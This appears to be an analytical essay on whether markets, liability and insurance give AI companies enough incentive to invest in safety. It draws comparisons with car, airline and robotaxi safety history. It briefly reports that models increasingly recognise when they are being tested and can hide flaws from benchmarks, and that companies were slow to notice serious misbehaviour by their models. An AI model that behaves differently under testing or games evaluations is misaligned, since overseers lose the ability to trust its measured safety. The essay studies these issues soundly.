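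Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016), a study for the RAND Corporation. American roads had about 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven. Self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that they were at least as safe. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years.

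These calculations assume that the product stays the same and that the trials resemble real use. AI companies replace their models every few months, and one version's record may not apply to the next. Tests can also mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often recognize when they are being tested. They also describe a study in which models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher, with errors such as unsafe medical advice, but scored about as well as other models on standard benchmarks.

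Suppose each failure costs a buyer $1 million, and one product fails once in a million tasks while another fails once in ten million. The safer product is worth 90 cents more per task. But the buyer can't tell which is safer, so both companies can charge the same price. The company that paid to make its product safer gets no return on that spending unless a tester that buyers trust can confirm the difference.

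A company can often see much more of how its model fails than its customers can. If the model handles a billion conversations, a failure that occurs once in a million will happen about a thousand times, and the company can find and fix it if users report it or its own monitoring catches it. But a disaster that has never happened gives the company no cases to study, so it may know little more than its customers about how likely the disaster is.

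### Racing for market share

Some precautions take time as well as money. Companies that hold back a model for further testing may lose customers to less careful rivals, as Bengio and colleagues point out. This could lead a company to skip a worthwhile precaution even if it could pay for all the damage it might cause.

Suppose the $1 billion measure from the earlier example also delays a release by three months, and the delay shifts 2% of a $500 billion company's value to its rivals. The measure now costs the company $11 billion. Society loses little from the extra $10 billion, because rivals gain most of what the company loses. But the company would refuse to spend $11 billion to prevent $2.5 billion of expected damage, even if it had to pay for all of that damage itself.

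If every company delayed by three months, none would fall behind and the measure would again cost each about $1 billion. Friedman describes this as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company cuts corners because it can't trust the others, although all might prefer to slow down together. Friedman quotes Musk, who said that fear of making "Terminator real" had slowed his work on AI and robots until he concluded that others would build them anyway.

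Financial trouble can lead a company to spend even less on preventing disasters. Trout discusses a model by Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a company can go bankrupt either from poor profits or from the cost of an accident. If poor profits are the greater danger, the company spends less on precautions than its limited assets alone would lead it to spend. Trout thinks this describes AI start-ups that lose billions of dollars a year and must keep growing to satisfy investors. Falling behind is a more immediate threat to them than a disaster that may never happen.

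Trout argues that racing already has this effect, citing news reports that companies rushed their tests for dangerous capabilities or ran them only after releasing a model. OpenAI also disbanded the team it had set up to work on controlling future superhuman systems. In a survey of machine-learning researchers, 70% said safety research should have higher priority. Fewer chose "much more" priority when the examples of safety research included biased decisions by AI, and Trout takes this as a sign that catastrophic risks are especially neglected.

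This evidence is suggestive but weak. The news reports don't show how much testing would have been enough, and OpenAI may have moved the team's work elsewhere. The survey covered safety research in general, so it can't separate underspending by companies from underspending by governments and universities.

### Overconfidence about small risks

A company might also spend too little because it misjudges the risk. Trout reviews research showing that people often treat very small probabilities as if they were zero, although they sometimes overreact to them. People also tend to think they are less likely than average to suffer a loss, and they underestimate dangers that don't easily come to mind. Managers have similar biases.

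Start-ups may be especially likely to spend too little on preventing rare disasters, because their founders tend to be unusually optimistic and tolerant of risk. Older companies in industries that have already had disasters tend to manage rare risks better. The AI industry is young, and no company has had more than a few years to learn how its systems fail.

Competition can also select for companies that underestimate the risk. Suppose five companies are deciding whether to release a dangerous kind of model without the $1 billion measure. The true chance of disaster is 0.1%, but their estimates range from 0.02% to 0.5%. The company with the lowest estimate is the most likely to go ahead. By its estimate, halving the risk prevents only $0.5 billion of expected damage, so it would skip the measure even if it expected to pay the full $5 trillion for a disaster. Trout calls this a version of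 the winner's curse, the tendency for auctions to be won by whoever most overestimates the value of the prize.

Companies are slow to learn from experience that they have made such mistakes when failures are rare. If the 0.1% chance applies to each year, a manager who skips the precaution for five years has a 99.5% chance of seeing no disaster, and may by then have been promoted for saving money. Managers often hold a post for only a few years, which makes it hard for a company to reward anyone for preventing an accident that might have happened decades later.

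This problem would remain even if liability law worked perfectly, because a company that wrongly believes a disaster is impossible won't expect to pay for one. But a widely publicised accident can make people overestimate a danger, and a company that does so may spend too much on preventing it.

### Expecting the government to step in

A company may also take less care if it expects the public to bear part of the cost of a disaster. Trout (2024) argues in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* that governments can't credibly promise to let a vital industry collapse or leave disaster victims without help. Economists call the resulting carelessness "charity hazard".

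If the owners of the $500 billion company expected a rescue to preserve half its value, they would have only $250 billion at stake. The $1 billion measure would be worth $0.125 billion to them, half as much as before. Even without a bailout, the government might provide emergency services, cheap loans or new contracts, or compensate victims whom the company would otherwise have to pay.

AI companies could count on government help only if the disaster were large enough to force the government to act and the industry were too important to lose. Trout thinks AI is increasingly too important to lose, because American administrations of both parties have come to see it as critical to the economy and national security.

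But there is little evidence that companies receive such help after accidents they caused. Trout looked briefly at the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill and found that the responsible companies got little charity, though they relied on the government's emergency response. A disaster could also turn the government against the industry. Nuclear companies faced a public and regulatory backlash after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, and AI companies that expected the same would have more reason to be careful.

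### Reputation, deep pockets and insurance

A possible backlash gives companies a reason to prevent disasters even if they would never have to pay for all the damage. Companies share part of this incentive, because one company's accident can ruin the reputation of a whole industry.

Suppose that five AI companies are each worth $500 billion, and that a disaster caused by any one of them would wipe out all five. A $1 billion measure that halves one company's 0.1% risk of causing such a disaster is worth only $0.25 billion to that company. But it is worth $1.25 billion to the five together, so they would gain by sharing the cost.

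American nuclear plant owners set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations only after a serious accident, at Three Mile Island. Trout describes how they realised that they were "hostages of each other". The institute inspects plants, spreads good practice and puts pressure on careless operators. It became unusually effective, backed by a federal regulator that could withdraw an operator's licence. AI companies share safety practices through the Frontier Model Forum, but Trout considers it far less influential. Distrust between rivals and competition law make cooperation harder.

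Large companies also have a lot of their own value to lose. In Evans and Gilpatric's model, a company that mainly fears being bankrupted by an accident may take more care than society would want. Rising valuations strengthen the incentive to take care. When Anthropic was valued at $60 billion, its owners had little financial reason to care whether a disaster would cost $100 billion or $1 trillion. Now that it is valued at $1.75 trillion, they have a strong reason to care, provided that a court would hold the company responsible.

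Insurers can make careless companies pay for distant risks before anything goes wrong by charging them higher premiums, and an insurer has no stake in which of its customers wins the race. Some insurers have also judged rare risks well. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, reports that nuclear insurers in the 1970s expected about one serious incident per 400 years of reactor operation, which turned out to be roughly right. The latest government report at the time had estimated one per 20,000 years.

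Current insurance covers very little of the risk of an AI catastrophe. Policies almost always exclude losses from war-like acts, nuclear or radiological harm, and failures of critical infrastructure. They also cap the payout for any one event. Even the $20 billion that Trout treats as the limit of commercial insurance would cover only 0.4% of a $5 trillion disaster. Very large companies can insure themselves through subsidiaries, but this gives them no independent check.

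Insurers may also find it cheaper to reduce what their customers owe than to reduce the harm those customers cause. Some cyber insurers have provided lawyers who stop investigators from sharing their findings with the company that was attacked, in case the findings prove negligence. Trout still thinks insurers could help prevent AI disasters, but only if governments set clear rules on who is liable and companies have to report more about their safeguards.

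### A model in which competition raises safety spending

Tsoy's *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) makes the best recent argument that markets already encourage safety. In Tsoy's model, one AI company supplies a language model to several competing businesses, for example travel agencies that use it as a customer-service chatbot. The chatbot saves the agencies money but sometimes makes costly mistakes, such as giving customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

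The AI company first decides how much to spend on making the model safer. It then negotiates a fee with each agency, and each agency decides how much extra safety training to pay for. Finally, the agencies compete for customers. An agency's cost for each unit it sells is

cost = a + b/N^β

N is the effective amount of safety data used to train an agency's chatbot, and a is the cost with perfect training. b measures how expensive the remaining mistakes are, and β measures how quickly they decline as the data grows. Safety data that the AI company collects helps every agency, but less than data an agency collects for its own needs.

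Tsoy finds that the agencies generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. An agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can win sales from its rivals, and it ignores the profits that those rivals lose. With m agencies whose services have a similarity of γ, on a scale from 0 to 1, a small cost saving is worth more to the agency than to the industry by a factor of

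(2 + γ(m − 2)) / (2 − γ)

For five agencies with a similarity of 0.8, this is about 3.7. If β is 1, each agency ends up with almost twice as much safety data as would maximize the industry's profits. In that example, the agencies also spend more than would maximize profits and consumers' welfare combined, as Tsoy measures it.

This result compares competing agencies with the same agencies working together, so it doesn't mean that adding more competitors always makes chatbots safer. If similarity and β stayed the same, going from two agencies to five would cut the safety data behind each chatbot by about 20%, as long as the agencies still paid for some of the training themselves. Each of the five would sell and earn less, so it would gain less from a safer chatbot.

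The AI company, by contrast, may spend too little. Its safety work benefits all the agencies, but its fees capture only part of that benefit. Suppose it has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, and the usefulness of its safety data to an agency grows with the square root of the amount. While the agencies are still paying for extra training, the company would use only a quarter as much safety data as would be best for the industry. The agencies would gain by paying it to use more, but they negotiate separately, and none wants to pay for the others' benefit.

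That finding matters for outside funding because the AI company in the economic model represents a developer such as OpenAI or Anthropic. Competition among travel agencies could make travel chatbots very safe while developers still do too little safety work on the underlying AI model. Spillovers between rival developers, which the economic model leaves out, could reduce that work further.

Tsoy makes several other simplifying assumptions. There is only one AI company, all the agencies are alike, and the chatbot doesn't give any agency enough of an advantage to drive the others out of business. Mistakes become steadily rarer as the AI company and the agencies add more data. Mistakes harm the agencies through lost reputation or fines, and the main measure of welfare leaves out any direct harm to consumers.

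Tsoy also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks. The model therefore supports the view that markets reward companies for reducing common product failures, at least when those failures cost the seller money. It gives no reason to expect markets to reward companies for preventing a disaster that has never happened, would harm bystanders, and would cost more than the company is worth.

### How much spending would be justified?

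In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.’s existential risk?*, Stanford economist Jones (2025) estimates what society as a whole should be willing to pay to prevent the worst such disaster, human extinction. The estimate starts from the value US government agencies place on preventing a death, about $10 million. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's economic output per person in the United States.

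In the main version of the model, AI carries a one-time 1% risk of extinction ten years from now. Spending could remove at most half of that risk. Devoting a full year's output to the problem would remove half of the removable part. Jones then asks what share of output people should give up each year for ten years, if they care only about their own lives and not about future generations. The answer is approximately

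share = W − 1/(ξT)

where W is the value of removing all the removable risk, measured in years of output. T is the number of years until the danger arrives, and ξ is the fraction of the removable risk that one year's output would remove.

By the time the danger arrives, an average 40-year-old would have about 30 years left to live, worth about 120 years of consumption today. Removing a 0.5% risk of losing those years is worth 0.6 years of output, so W is 0.6. With ξ at 0.5 and T at 10, the second term is 0.2 and the formula gives 40%. The formula is an approximation that works poorly for shares this large. The exact answer is 15.8% of output every year.

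Jones also ran ten million simulations with different values for the uncertain quantities. The risk of extinction, for example, could be anything from 0% to 2%.

| | Risk up to 2% | Risk up to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| Average best share of output | 8.1% | 20.7% |
| Simulations in which spending at least 1% was best | 65.1% | 86.5% |
| Simulations in which spending nothing was best | 33.1% | 12.8% |

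Spending nothing is best when ξ × T × W is less than 1. This product is 3 in the main version. If the risk of extinction were 0.1% instead of 1%, the product would be 0.3 and no spending would be worthwhile. Spending nothing could also be best for a larger risk if money did little to reduce it.

The estimate's weakest assumption is the fraction of the extinction risk that a given amount of spending would remove. Nobody has measured this, which is why Jones chose a wide range of values. The estimate also covers every method of preventing extinction, so it includes no separate figure for reliability research, most of which deals with much smaller failures.

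Still, Jones's calculation shows why people acting separately could spend far less on safety than they would want to spend together. A customer who would pay $100,000 to avoid a 1% risk of death can't buy that protection by choosing a safer chatbot, because other companies' systems could still cause the disaster. If the companies did become safer, people who had paid nothing would be protected too. Jones thinks society is very likely spending too little, and suggests further research on whether governments should tax AI chips to pay for safety work.

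## Did customer demand make cars and aircraft safe?

Economic theory predicts that companies will protect customers from dangers the customers can see, but do less about dangers that are hidden or fall on other people. Cars and aircraft are good test cases because governments have counted deaths in crashes of both for decades.

Car buyers were more willing to pay for safety than the industry used to claim. But their demand mostly took effect after others had done the research, published test results or set a minimum standard. Airline passengers had even less direct influence, and regulation and shared information probably did more than passenger demand to make flying safe. Nobody can completely separate these influences, because several often changed at once.

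### Ford's safety campaign

In September 1955 Ford launched its new cars with advertisements about surviving a crash. Every car had stronger door latches and a steering wheel that would collapse slowly under the driver's weight. For $25, buyers could add seat belts and a padded dashboard. *Seat Belts* (Ronan, 1979), a history written for the US Department of Transportation, reports that Ford set aside a third of its $22 million advertising budget to promote safety.

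Ford's engineers designed these parts, but much of the evidence behind them came from outside the company. Hugh DeHaven of Cornell University had studied survivable air crashes for the military in the 1940s. Cornell then studied car crashes, with sponsors including an insurance company, a seat belt manufacturer and the US Army's surgeon general. Police and doctors in three states filled in detailed forms on every crash in their areas. The forms showed that being thrown from the car more than doubled the risk of a significant injury, though many drivers believed it would save their lives.

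Chevrolet pulled ahead of Ford that winter, and by March Ford was running new advertisements about style and performance. The Henry Ford's *1956 Ford Ad, "You'll Be Safer in a '56 Ford!"* recounts that many in the industry concluded that "Safety doesn't sell". Ronan disagrees, and the market shares give that view some support.

| Share of new US car registrations | 1954 | 1955 | 1956 |
|---|---|---|---|
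| General Motors (GM) | 50.7% | 50.8% | 50.8% |
| Ford | 30.9% | 27.6% | 28.4% |
| Chrysler | 12.9% | 16.8% | 15.5% |

Ford's factory sales fell by 25.5% in 1956, slightly less than the 26.6% fall across the whole industry. Ford reported that one buyer in seven ordered seat belts (11% by another count) and that 45% ordered padding. Only 4% had ordered power steering in its first year. Ford needed 1,000 belt buckles a day from suppliers used to making about 50 a month, so some buyers who wanted belts may not have got them.

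The campaign evidently didn't ruin Ford, but it is hard to say whether it helped. Chevrolet had restyled its cars that year and Ford had barely changed its own, which could have hidden any benefit from the safety advertisements. But Ford's share rose again in 1957, to 30.4%, after it went back to selling style and speed. The order figures are more informative than market share. About one in seven buyers wanted belts enough to pay for them.

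Buyers also had trouble telling good seat belts from bad ones. The magazine publisher Consumers Union tested 39 brands in 1956, and two-thirds failed to meet minimum standards, including belts that Chevrolet and three other makes offered as options. The carmakers' trade association, which GM dominated, had opposed work on a common standard.

Competition did have one clear effect on GM, which had said it would not offer belts but changed its mind within months of Ford's launch. Ronan also repeats Ralph Nader's account that GM executives pressed Ford to end the campaign, though poor sales would be enough to explain why it ended.

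Ronan estimates that Ford's retreat caused 200,000 unnecessary deaths over ten years, which is surely far too high. Ford estimated that belts in every vehicle would save 20,000 lives a year, and Ronan counts that full saving from the start, when only new cars would have had belts. Ronan also assumes that people would have worn them. Nash, a smaller carmaker, had fitted belts to 40,000 cars in 1949 and found a year later that only 1,000 had been used.

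### The 1966 safety law

Liability gave carmakers little reason to make crashes survivable. In *Evans v. General Motors* (1966), a federal appeals court ruled that a carmaker had no duty to design a car that was safe to crash in. Another appeals court ruled the opposite way in *Larsen v. General Motors* two years later, but by then Congress had passed a car safety law.

In *Unsafe at Any Speed* (1965), Ralph Nader, a young lawyer, accused carmakers of knowingly selling dangerous designs, above all GM's Chevrolet Corvair. GM hired private detectives to investigate him, and its president had to apologise before a Senate subcommittee. In September 1966 a new law let the federal government set safety standards for all new cars. According to Econlib, the early requirements included seat belts, a padded instrument panel and a steering column that absorbs energy. Ford had sold versions of all three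 ten years earlier.

In 1980 only 11% of Americans wore a seat belt, although the law had required carmakers to install them in new cars for more than a decade. Most people were evidently unwilling to take two seconds to fasten a belt they had already paid for. States then began to make wearing them compulsory, starting with New York in 1984, and use reached 86% by 2012.

### Did drivers cancel out the benefit?

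In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that the new standards had saved no lives. People who feel safer may drive faster or follow other cars more closely, and the extra crashes can cancel out the benefit. Economists call this offsetting behaviour, or the Peltzman effect.

Suppose a device cuts the chance that a crash is fatal by a share e, and the number of crashes grows by a share g. Then

deaths with the device ÷ deaths without it = (1 − e)(1 + g)

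Engineering studies at the time implied that annual deaths would be 20% higher without the required devices, which means e was about 17%. If drivers responded by having 20% more crashes, deaths would be 0.83 × 1.2, or about 1, times their earlier level, so the devices would save no lives overall. Pedestrians would be worse off, because they would face more crashes with no belt or padding to protect them.

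Peltzman fitted the death rates of earlier years to factors such as income, alcohol and the share of young drivers to predict what would have happened without the law. In *Sam Peltzman Thinks You Should Belt Up* (Peltzman and Strong), he recalls that comparing this prediction with actual deaths showed no benefit from the law. His 1975 paper attributed this partly to riskier driving and partly to customers, who would have bought some of the safety equipment anyway. Critics now make the same argument about customer demand when they discuss outside funding for AI reliability.

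Few later studies found an offset as large as Peltzman's. *Critique of Sam Peltzman's Study* rebuilt the equations and found them too unstable to use for prediction. Crandall and Graham (1984), in *Automobile safety regulation and offsetting behaviour*, found some offsetting in national data, but it was much smaller than the safety devices' direct benefit. Cohen and Einav, in *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior*, compared belt use and deaths across US states and found that belts reduced total deaths, though by less than the government had estimated. They found no significant evidence of riskier driving. A reassessment with 22 more years of data associates the stricter belt laws with 5% to 9% fewer deaths among people in cars. FORRT's *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior* lists this reassessment as a successful replication.

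Winston, Maheshri and Mannering (2006) provide the main later evidence for Peltzman's view in *An Exploration of the Offset Hypothesis Using Disaggregate Data*. They followed 1,307 drivers in Washington State from 1992 to 1996, about 270 of whom switched to a car with airbags. They found that neither airbags nor antilock brakes had a statistically significant effect on collisions or injuries, and concluded that drivers traded the extra safety for faster trips.

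Their data don't support so strong a conclusion. They estimate that airbags cut the chance of an evident injury by about 20%, with a standard error of 25 percentage points. The 95% interval runs from roughly a 69% cut to a 29% increase, which includes both no benefit and the 40% cut the government had predicted. Only 32 of the 646 accidents in the sample involved even a possible injury.

Offsetting behaviour is clearer among racing drivers. Essential Scholars (2023) cites a study of NASCAR, in which a compulsory head-and-neck restraint almost eliminated serious driver injuries but increased accidents per race. Racing drivers gain much more from taking risks than commuters do, so they are probably an extreme case. For ordinary drivers, the evidence suggests that offsetting behaviour is real but usually smaller than the safety benefit.

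### How many lives did the technology save?

The fullest accounting comes from the US government's road safety agency, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). In *Lives saved by vehicle safety technologies*, Kahane (2015) started with the people who had died in actual crashes, then used a statistical model and the agency's earlier estimates of how well each safety device works to calculate how many more would have died without the devices.

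Vehicle safety technology saved 613,501 lives from 1960 to 2012, according to Global NCAP's *Vehicle Safety Technology Has Saved Over 600,000 Lives Since 1960 Says NHTSA*. Seat belts accounted for more than 330,000 of these. Safety+Health's *NHTSA* reports that the number of lives saved each year rose from 115 in 1960 to 27,621 in 2012. The death rate among people in cars and light trucks fell by 81% over the same period, partly because roads improved.

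The model estimates what would have happened in the same crashes without the safety technology, so it can't detect extra crashes caused by riskier driving. It also doesn't distinguish lives saved by belts that customers chose in 1960 from lives saved by belts that the law required in 1970. Its total is therefore good evidence that the technology worked, but much weaker evidence about whether regulators or customers deserve the credit.

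### Airbags and the buyers who wanted them

GM planned to build a million cars with airbags in the mid-1970s. It built about 10,000, then stopped, blaming a lack of demand. GM officials acknowledged that the company's failure to promote airbags was part of the reason.

By 1992 more than half of all new American cars had at least one airbag, six years before federal law required airbags in every new car. *Automobile Air Bags in the 1990s* (Mannering and Winston, 1995) found that carmakers offered them because customers were willing to pay. Customers became more willing as they heard from friends and the media how airbags had performed in real crashes. Invention & Technology's *The Rough Road To Air Bags* describes a 1990 crash in which two Chryslers collided on a blind hilltop at a closing speed of 70 miles per hour. Both drivers walked away with minor injuries, though one had not been wearing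 a seat belt.

Mannering and Winston conclude that the market for airbags worked efficiently, which makes airbags the best evidence from cars that customer demand improves safety. But a federal rule had already required carmakers to phase in automatic protection between the 1987 and 1990 model years. They could install either airbags or belts that fastened themselves, which many drivers hated. The demand for airbags therefore shows that buyers would pay for the better of the two options, but not how soon airbags would have spread without the rule.

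Demand also grew only after enough crashes had happened for people to see the benefit. And buyers missed a rarer problem. Winston and colleagues mention claims that early airbags killed more than 100 children and small adults, who couldn't withstand the force of an airbag opening in a low-speed crash.

### Ratings that let buyers see safety

Crash tests let buyers compare the safety of cars without waiting for data on road deaths. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, began publishing results in 1979 and later turned them into star ratings. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers, began its own front-end tests in 1995. IIHS later found that drivers of cars with its top rating in that test were 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with the bottom rating.

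Carmakers respond quickly to a new test. In 2012 IIHS introduced a crash test in which only the outer quarter of the car's front, on the driver's side, hits a barrier. Only three of the first 11 luxury and near-luxury models did acceptably well, and manufacturers soon strengthened their designs. In 2016 IIHS ran the same test on the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that all protected the driver well, and only one protected the passenger to the same standard.

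Some carmakers had evidently improved only the side that IIHS measured. IIHS could fix the problem by adding a passenger-side test only because it kept checking after the first results looked good. AI companies are similarly tempted to improve only what is measured when popular benchmarks give no credit for "I don't know".

Ratings are also the clearest example in this history of outside spending that led companies to do more. Insurers and taxpayers paid for the tests, and carmakers paid to redesign their cars, which cost much more. No single carmaker could have run a ratings programme that buyers trusted.

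### What a crash costs an airline

Airline passengers can't inspect an aircraft, but they can avoid an airline that has just had a crash. In *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988), Severin Borenstein and Martin Zimmerman tested whether this makes unsafe flying expensive for airlines. They compared US airlines' share prices before and after serious accidents between 1960 and 1985. On average, the airline's shares lost about 1% of their value, or around $4.5 million, on the first day of trading after an accident. That is much less than the harm from a crash that may kill a hundred people.

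They also found that before the US government deregulated air travel in 1978, passengers hardly changed their bookings after an accident. After deregulation, there was weak evidence that they stayed away.

Mark Mitchell and Michael Maloney separated crashes by cause in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989). An airline's shares fell by about 2% when it was to blame for a crash, for example through pilot error, and did not fall significantly otherwise. Higher insurance premiums accounted for part of the loss, and damage to the airline's reputation probably explains much of the rest. Investors could tell careless airlines from unlucky ones, which supports the idea that markets punish unreliability, but the punishment was small.

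In *Profitability and Product Quality* (1990), Nancy Rose studied whether profits affect safety, rather than the reverse, using data on 35 US airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profit margins went on to have more accidents, especially if they were small. This fits the theory that companies in financial trouble cut back on precautions, but Rose's data can't completely rule out that something else, such as poor management, caused both.

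### One failure in a billion hours

Regulators ask for far more safety than a passenger could check. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) expects any single system failure that could destroy an airliner to happen no more than about once in a billion flight hours. The figure came from past accidents and some simple arithmetic. Airliners had been having about one serious accident per million hours, and about a tenth of these were due to system failures. Regulators wanted new aircraft to do no worse, which allowed one such accident in ten million hours. They then assumed that an aircraft had about 100 ways to fail catastrophically and divided the allowance among them:

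10^−6 × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10^−9

No manufacturer can show through flight testing alone that a failure happens less than once in a billion hours. It would need three billion hours without the failure to be 95% confident, by the same calculation that Kalra and Paddock used for self-driving cars. Engineers instead build in backups and calculate the chance that all the systems fail together. If three independent systems each fail once in 1,000 hours, all three will fail in the same hour about once in a billion hours. This calculation assumes that the systems fail independently, so it doesn't hold if one fault can disable all three.

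Airlines also share information about accidents that nearly happened. In December 1974 a TWA airliner hit a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, killing all 92 people on board. A United Airlines crew had almost made the same mistake a few weeks earlier. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning other airlines. In 1976 the FAA and NASA set up a confidential reporting scheme. NASA runs it, so pilots do not have to report their mistakes to the agency that can punish them, and the FAA waives penalties for most honest mistakes that are reported promptly.

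An airline that paid for such a scheme by itself would have helped its rivals at its own expense. Passengers gained a great deal from the scheme, but none of them could have obtained it by choosing a different airline.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The 737 MAX shows how these protections can fail. One crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, killing 189 people, and another in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 157. In both cases, flight control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated that the aircraft was close to stalling. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on one at a time. Boeing had also left the software out of the pilots' manual.

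Boeing assumed in its safety analysis that pilots would recognise a malfunction and correct it within seconds. It therefore rated the failure as less than catastrophic, so the billion-hour standard did not apply. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. After the first crash, the FAA estimated internally that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nothing changed. It let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on a fix.

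Customer demand was part of the cause. Boeing's direct customers, the airlines, wanted a more efficient aircraft that their existing 737 pilots could fly without expensive simulator training. Boeing promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if regulators required that training. It was also racing to match a new model from its European rival, Airbus.

Boeing put the direct cost of the 737 MAX crisis at around $20 billion. At the $10 million per life that US agencies use, the 346 deaths were a loss of about $3.5 billion. Boeing was worth far more than either amount, so it could not have expected to escape the cost through bankruptcy. It had a strong financial reason to prevent the crashes but failed because it misjudged a rare risk while under pressure from a rival. Larger damages alone would not have corrected that misjudgement, though a more independent check on Boeing's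 assumptions might have.

### Robotaxis

Driverless taxis are a more recent case, and their reliability depends on AI. Much of the early research had public backing. In 2005 a Stanford team won the US military research agency's desert race for driverless cars, and the team's leader later started Google's self-driving project, which became Waymo.

*Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, November 2026) reported Waymo's own figure that its cars had been involved in 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Waymo counts 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for people, or about 182 crashes where human drivers would have had 1,023. It takes the data on its own crashes from reports that federal rules require it to file, and it publishes enough detail for others to repeat the analysis.

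The comparison depends on how it accounts for unreported crashes. Waymo raised the human figure to allow for the 32% of injury crashes that nobody reports to the police. Without this adjustment, the reduction would be about 74%. An independent study, IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), instead removed Waymo crashes that a person would probably not have reported.

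| Who produced the figures | Driverless miles | Fewer injury crashes | Other result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 271 million, to June 2026 | 82% | 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries |
| IIHS | About 50 million, 2021 to 2024 | 81% | 68% fewer crashes of the kind people report |

The two results agree closely on injuries, so the advantage is probably real, but it varies by city. IIHS found 76% fewer reportable crashes than for human drivers in Phoenix, 35% fewer in San Francisco, and slightly more in Austin, where there was little data.

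Waymo's human benchmark, however, leaves out freeways, where regulators found a serious problem. On November 11, 2026, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after three had entered an active construction closure and another had tried to get around police cars that were holding back traffic. The state called this an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo said nobody had been hurt and paused driverless freeway rides nationwide.

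It was Waymo's second pause of the year. *Why Did Waymo Pull Its Robotaxis Off Highways?* (Roads & Bridges) reports that the company had already recalled about 4,000 cars after 13 similar incidents. Waymo began returning to freeways in late July, and the incidents resumed. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight between October 1 and November 6 and three more on November 9. Waymo then issued two further recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 cars. One concerned closed freeway lanes, and the other concerned cars failing to stay stopped when police signalled by hand. At the end of November, Waymo was still working on a remedy for one of them.

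Passengers had little reason to demand a fix. The people most at risk in a closed lane are road workers, who aren't Waymo's customers. Waymo was also still giving more than half a million rides a week on city streets. California acted before anyone was hurt, and will keep the restrictions until Waymo shows that its cars can handle such hazards. The threat is credible because a rival, Cruise, had lost its permits to run a driverless service and to test without a driver, according to a California State Assembly document.

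Riders may well want safe robotaxis, and Waymo's good record on city streets is consistent with that. But riders can't easily choose the safest company. Federal rules require all operators to report crashes, but not the miles they drive. Only Waymo voluntarily publishes its mileage, so IIHS could not calculate crash rates for its competitors.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

Crashes are easy to count because police record them and insurers pay for them, and researchers can divide the total by miles travelled. No comparable figures exist for AI. A chatbot's bad medical advice may do harm weeks later, and the user may never connect the two. Some AI failures leave a clear record, such as a deleted database, but companies rarely publish how many tasks their agents attempted. Anyone setting up a ratings programme for AI would first have to decide what to count, and then persuade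 companies to supply the data.

The people who die in cars and aircraft are often the customers. A driver who paid for an airbag in 1990 was protecting themselves, which is about the strongest reason anyone can have to pay for reliability. But when an AI system helps a criminal or breaks into another company's computers, the person who chose the product may lose nothing. The victims are more like the pedestrians in Peltzman's study and the road workers on California's freeways, whom customer demand did little to protect.

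Even the worst air crash kills hundreds of people, not millions. Boeing survived the 737 MAX crashes, investigators established what went wrong, and other manufacturers could learn from it. An industry can't learn this way from a disaster so large that it must not happen even once.

Designs also change much faster in AI. Kahane could estimate the value of seat belts because the same basic device stayed in use for half a century. Bryan Reimer, a researcher at MIT, warned in Sataua's article that Waymo's software and vehicles change constantly, so many of its miles may have been driven by a system that no longer exists. Chatbots' track records go out of date in the same way.

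Faster change lets companies fix faults sooner. Safer cars took decades to replace the old ones, while Waymo had corrected one of its two November faults with a software update before it filed the recall. But all of its cars had the same fault to begin with. A mistake in shared software can affect thousands of cars at once, unlike one driver's bad habit.

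## Is it enough to fix AI failures after they appear?

If AI companies can correct most faults with a quick software update, as Waymo did with one of its November faults, research that tries to anticipate failures may be a waste of money, because engineers will learn what to fix from the first few incidents.

Fixing failures after they appear works well for faults that are common and easy to notice, but does almost nothing about a disaster that would happen only once. It also depends on somebody noticing the failure, and in 2025 and 2026 AI companies took between three days and seven months to notice serious misbehaviour by their own models.

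### A simple model of repair

Suppose a fault strikes with probability r each time someone uses a product, and the company removes it for good after its first appearance. The fault stays hidden for N uses with probability (1 − r)^N, which for small r is very close to

e^(−rN)

If the company did nothing, the fault would cause rN failures on average. If the company repaired it immediately after the first failure, the fault would cause at most one, for an average of 1 − e^(−rN). The table shows the difference after 100 million uses.

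| How often the fault strikes | Chance that it has appeared | Average failures without repair | Average failures with repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 uses | Almost 100% | 100,000 | 1 |
| 1 in a million | Almost 100% | 100 | 1 |
| 1 in 100 million | 63% | 1 | 0.63 |
| 1 in a billion | 9.5% | 0.1 | 0.095 |

Repair prevents all but one of the 100,000 failures in the top row. In the bottom row it prevents only about 5% of the expected harm, because a fault that rare will probably never cause a second failure, and only work done in advance can prevent the first.

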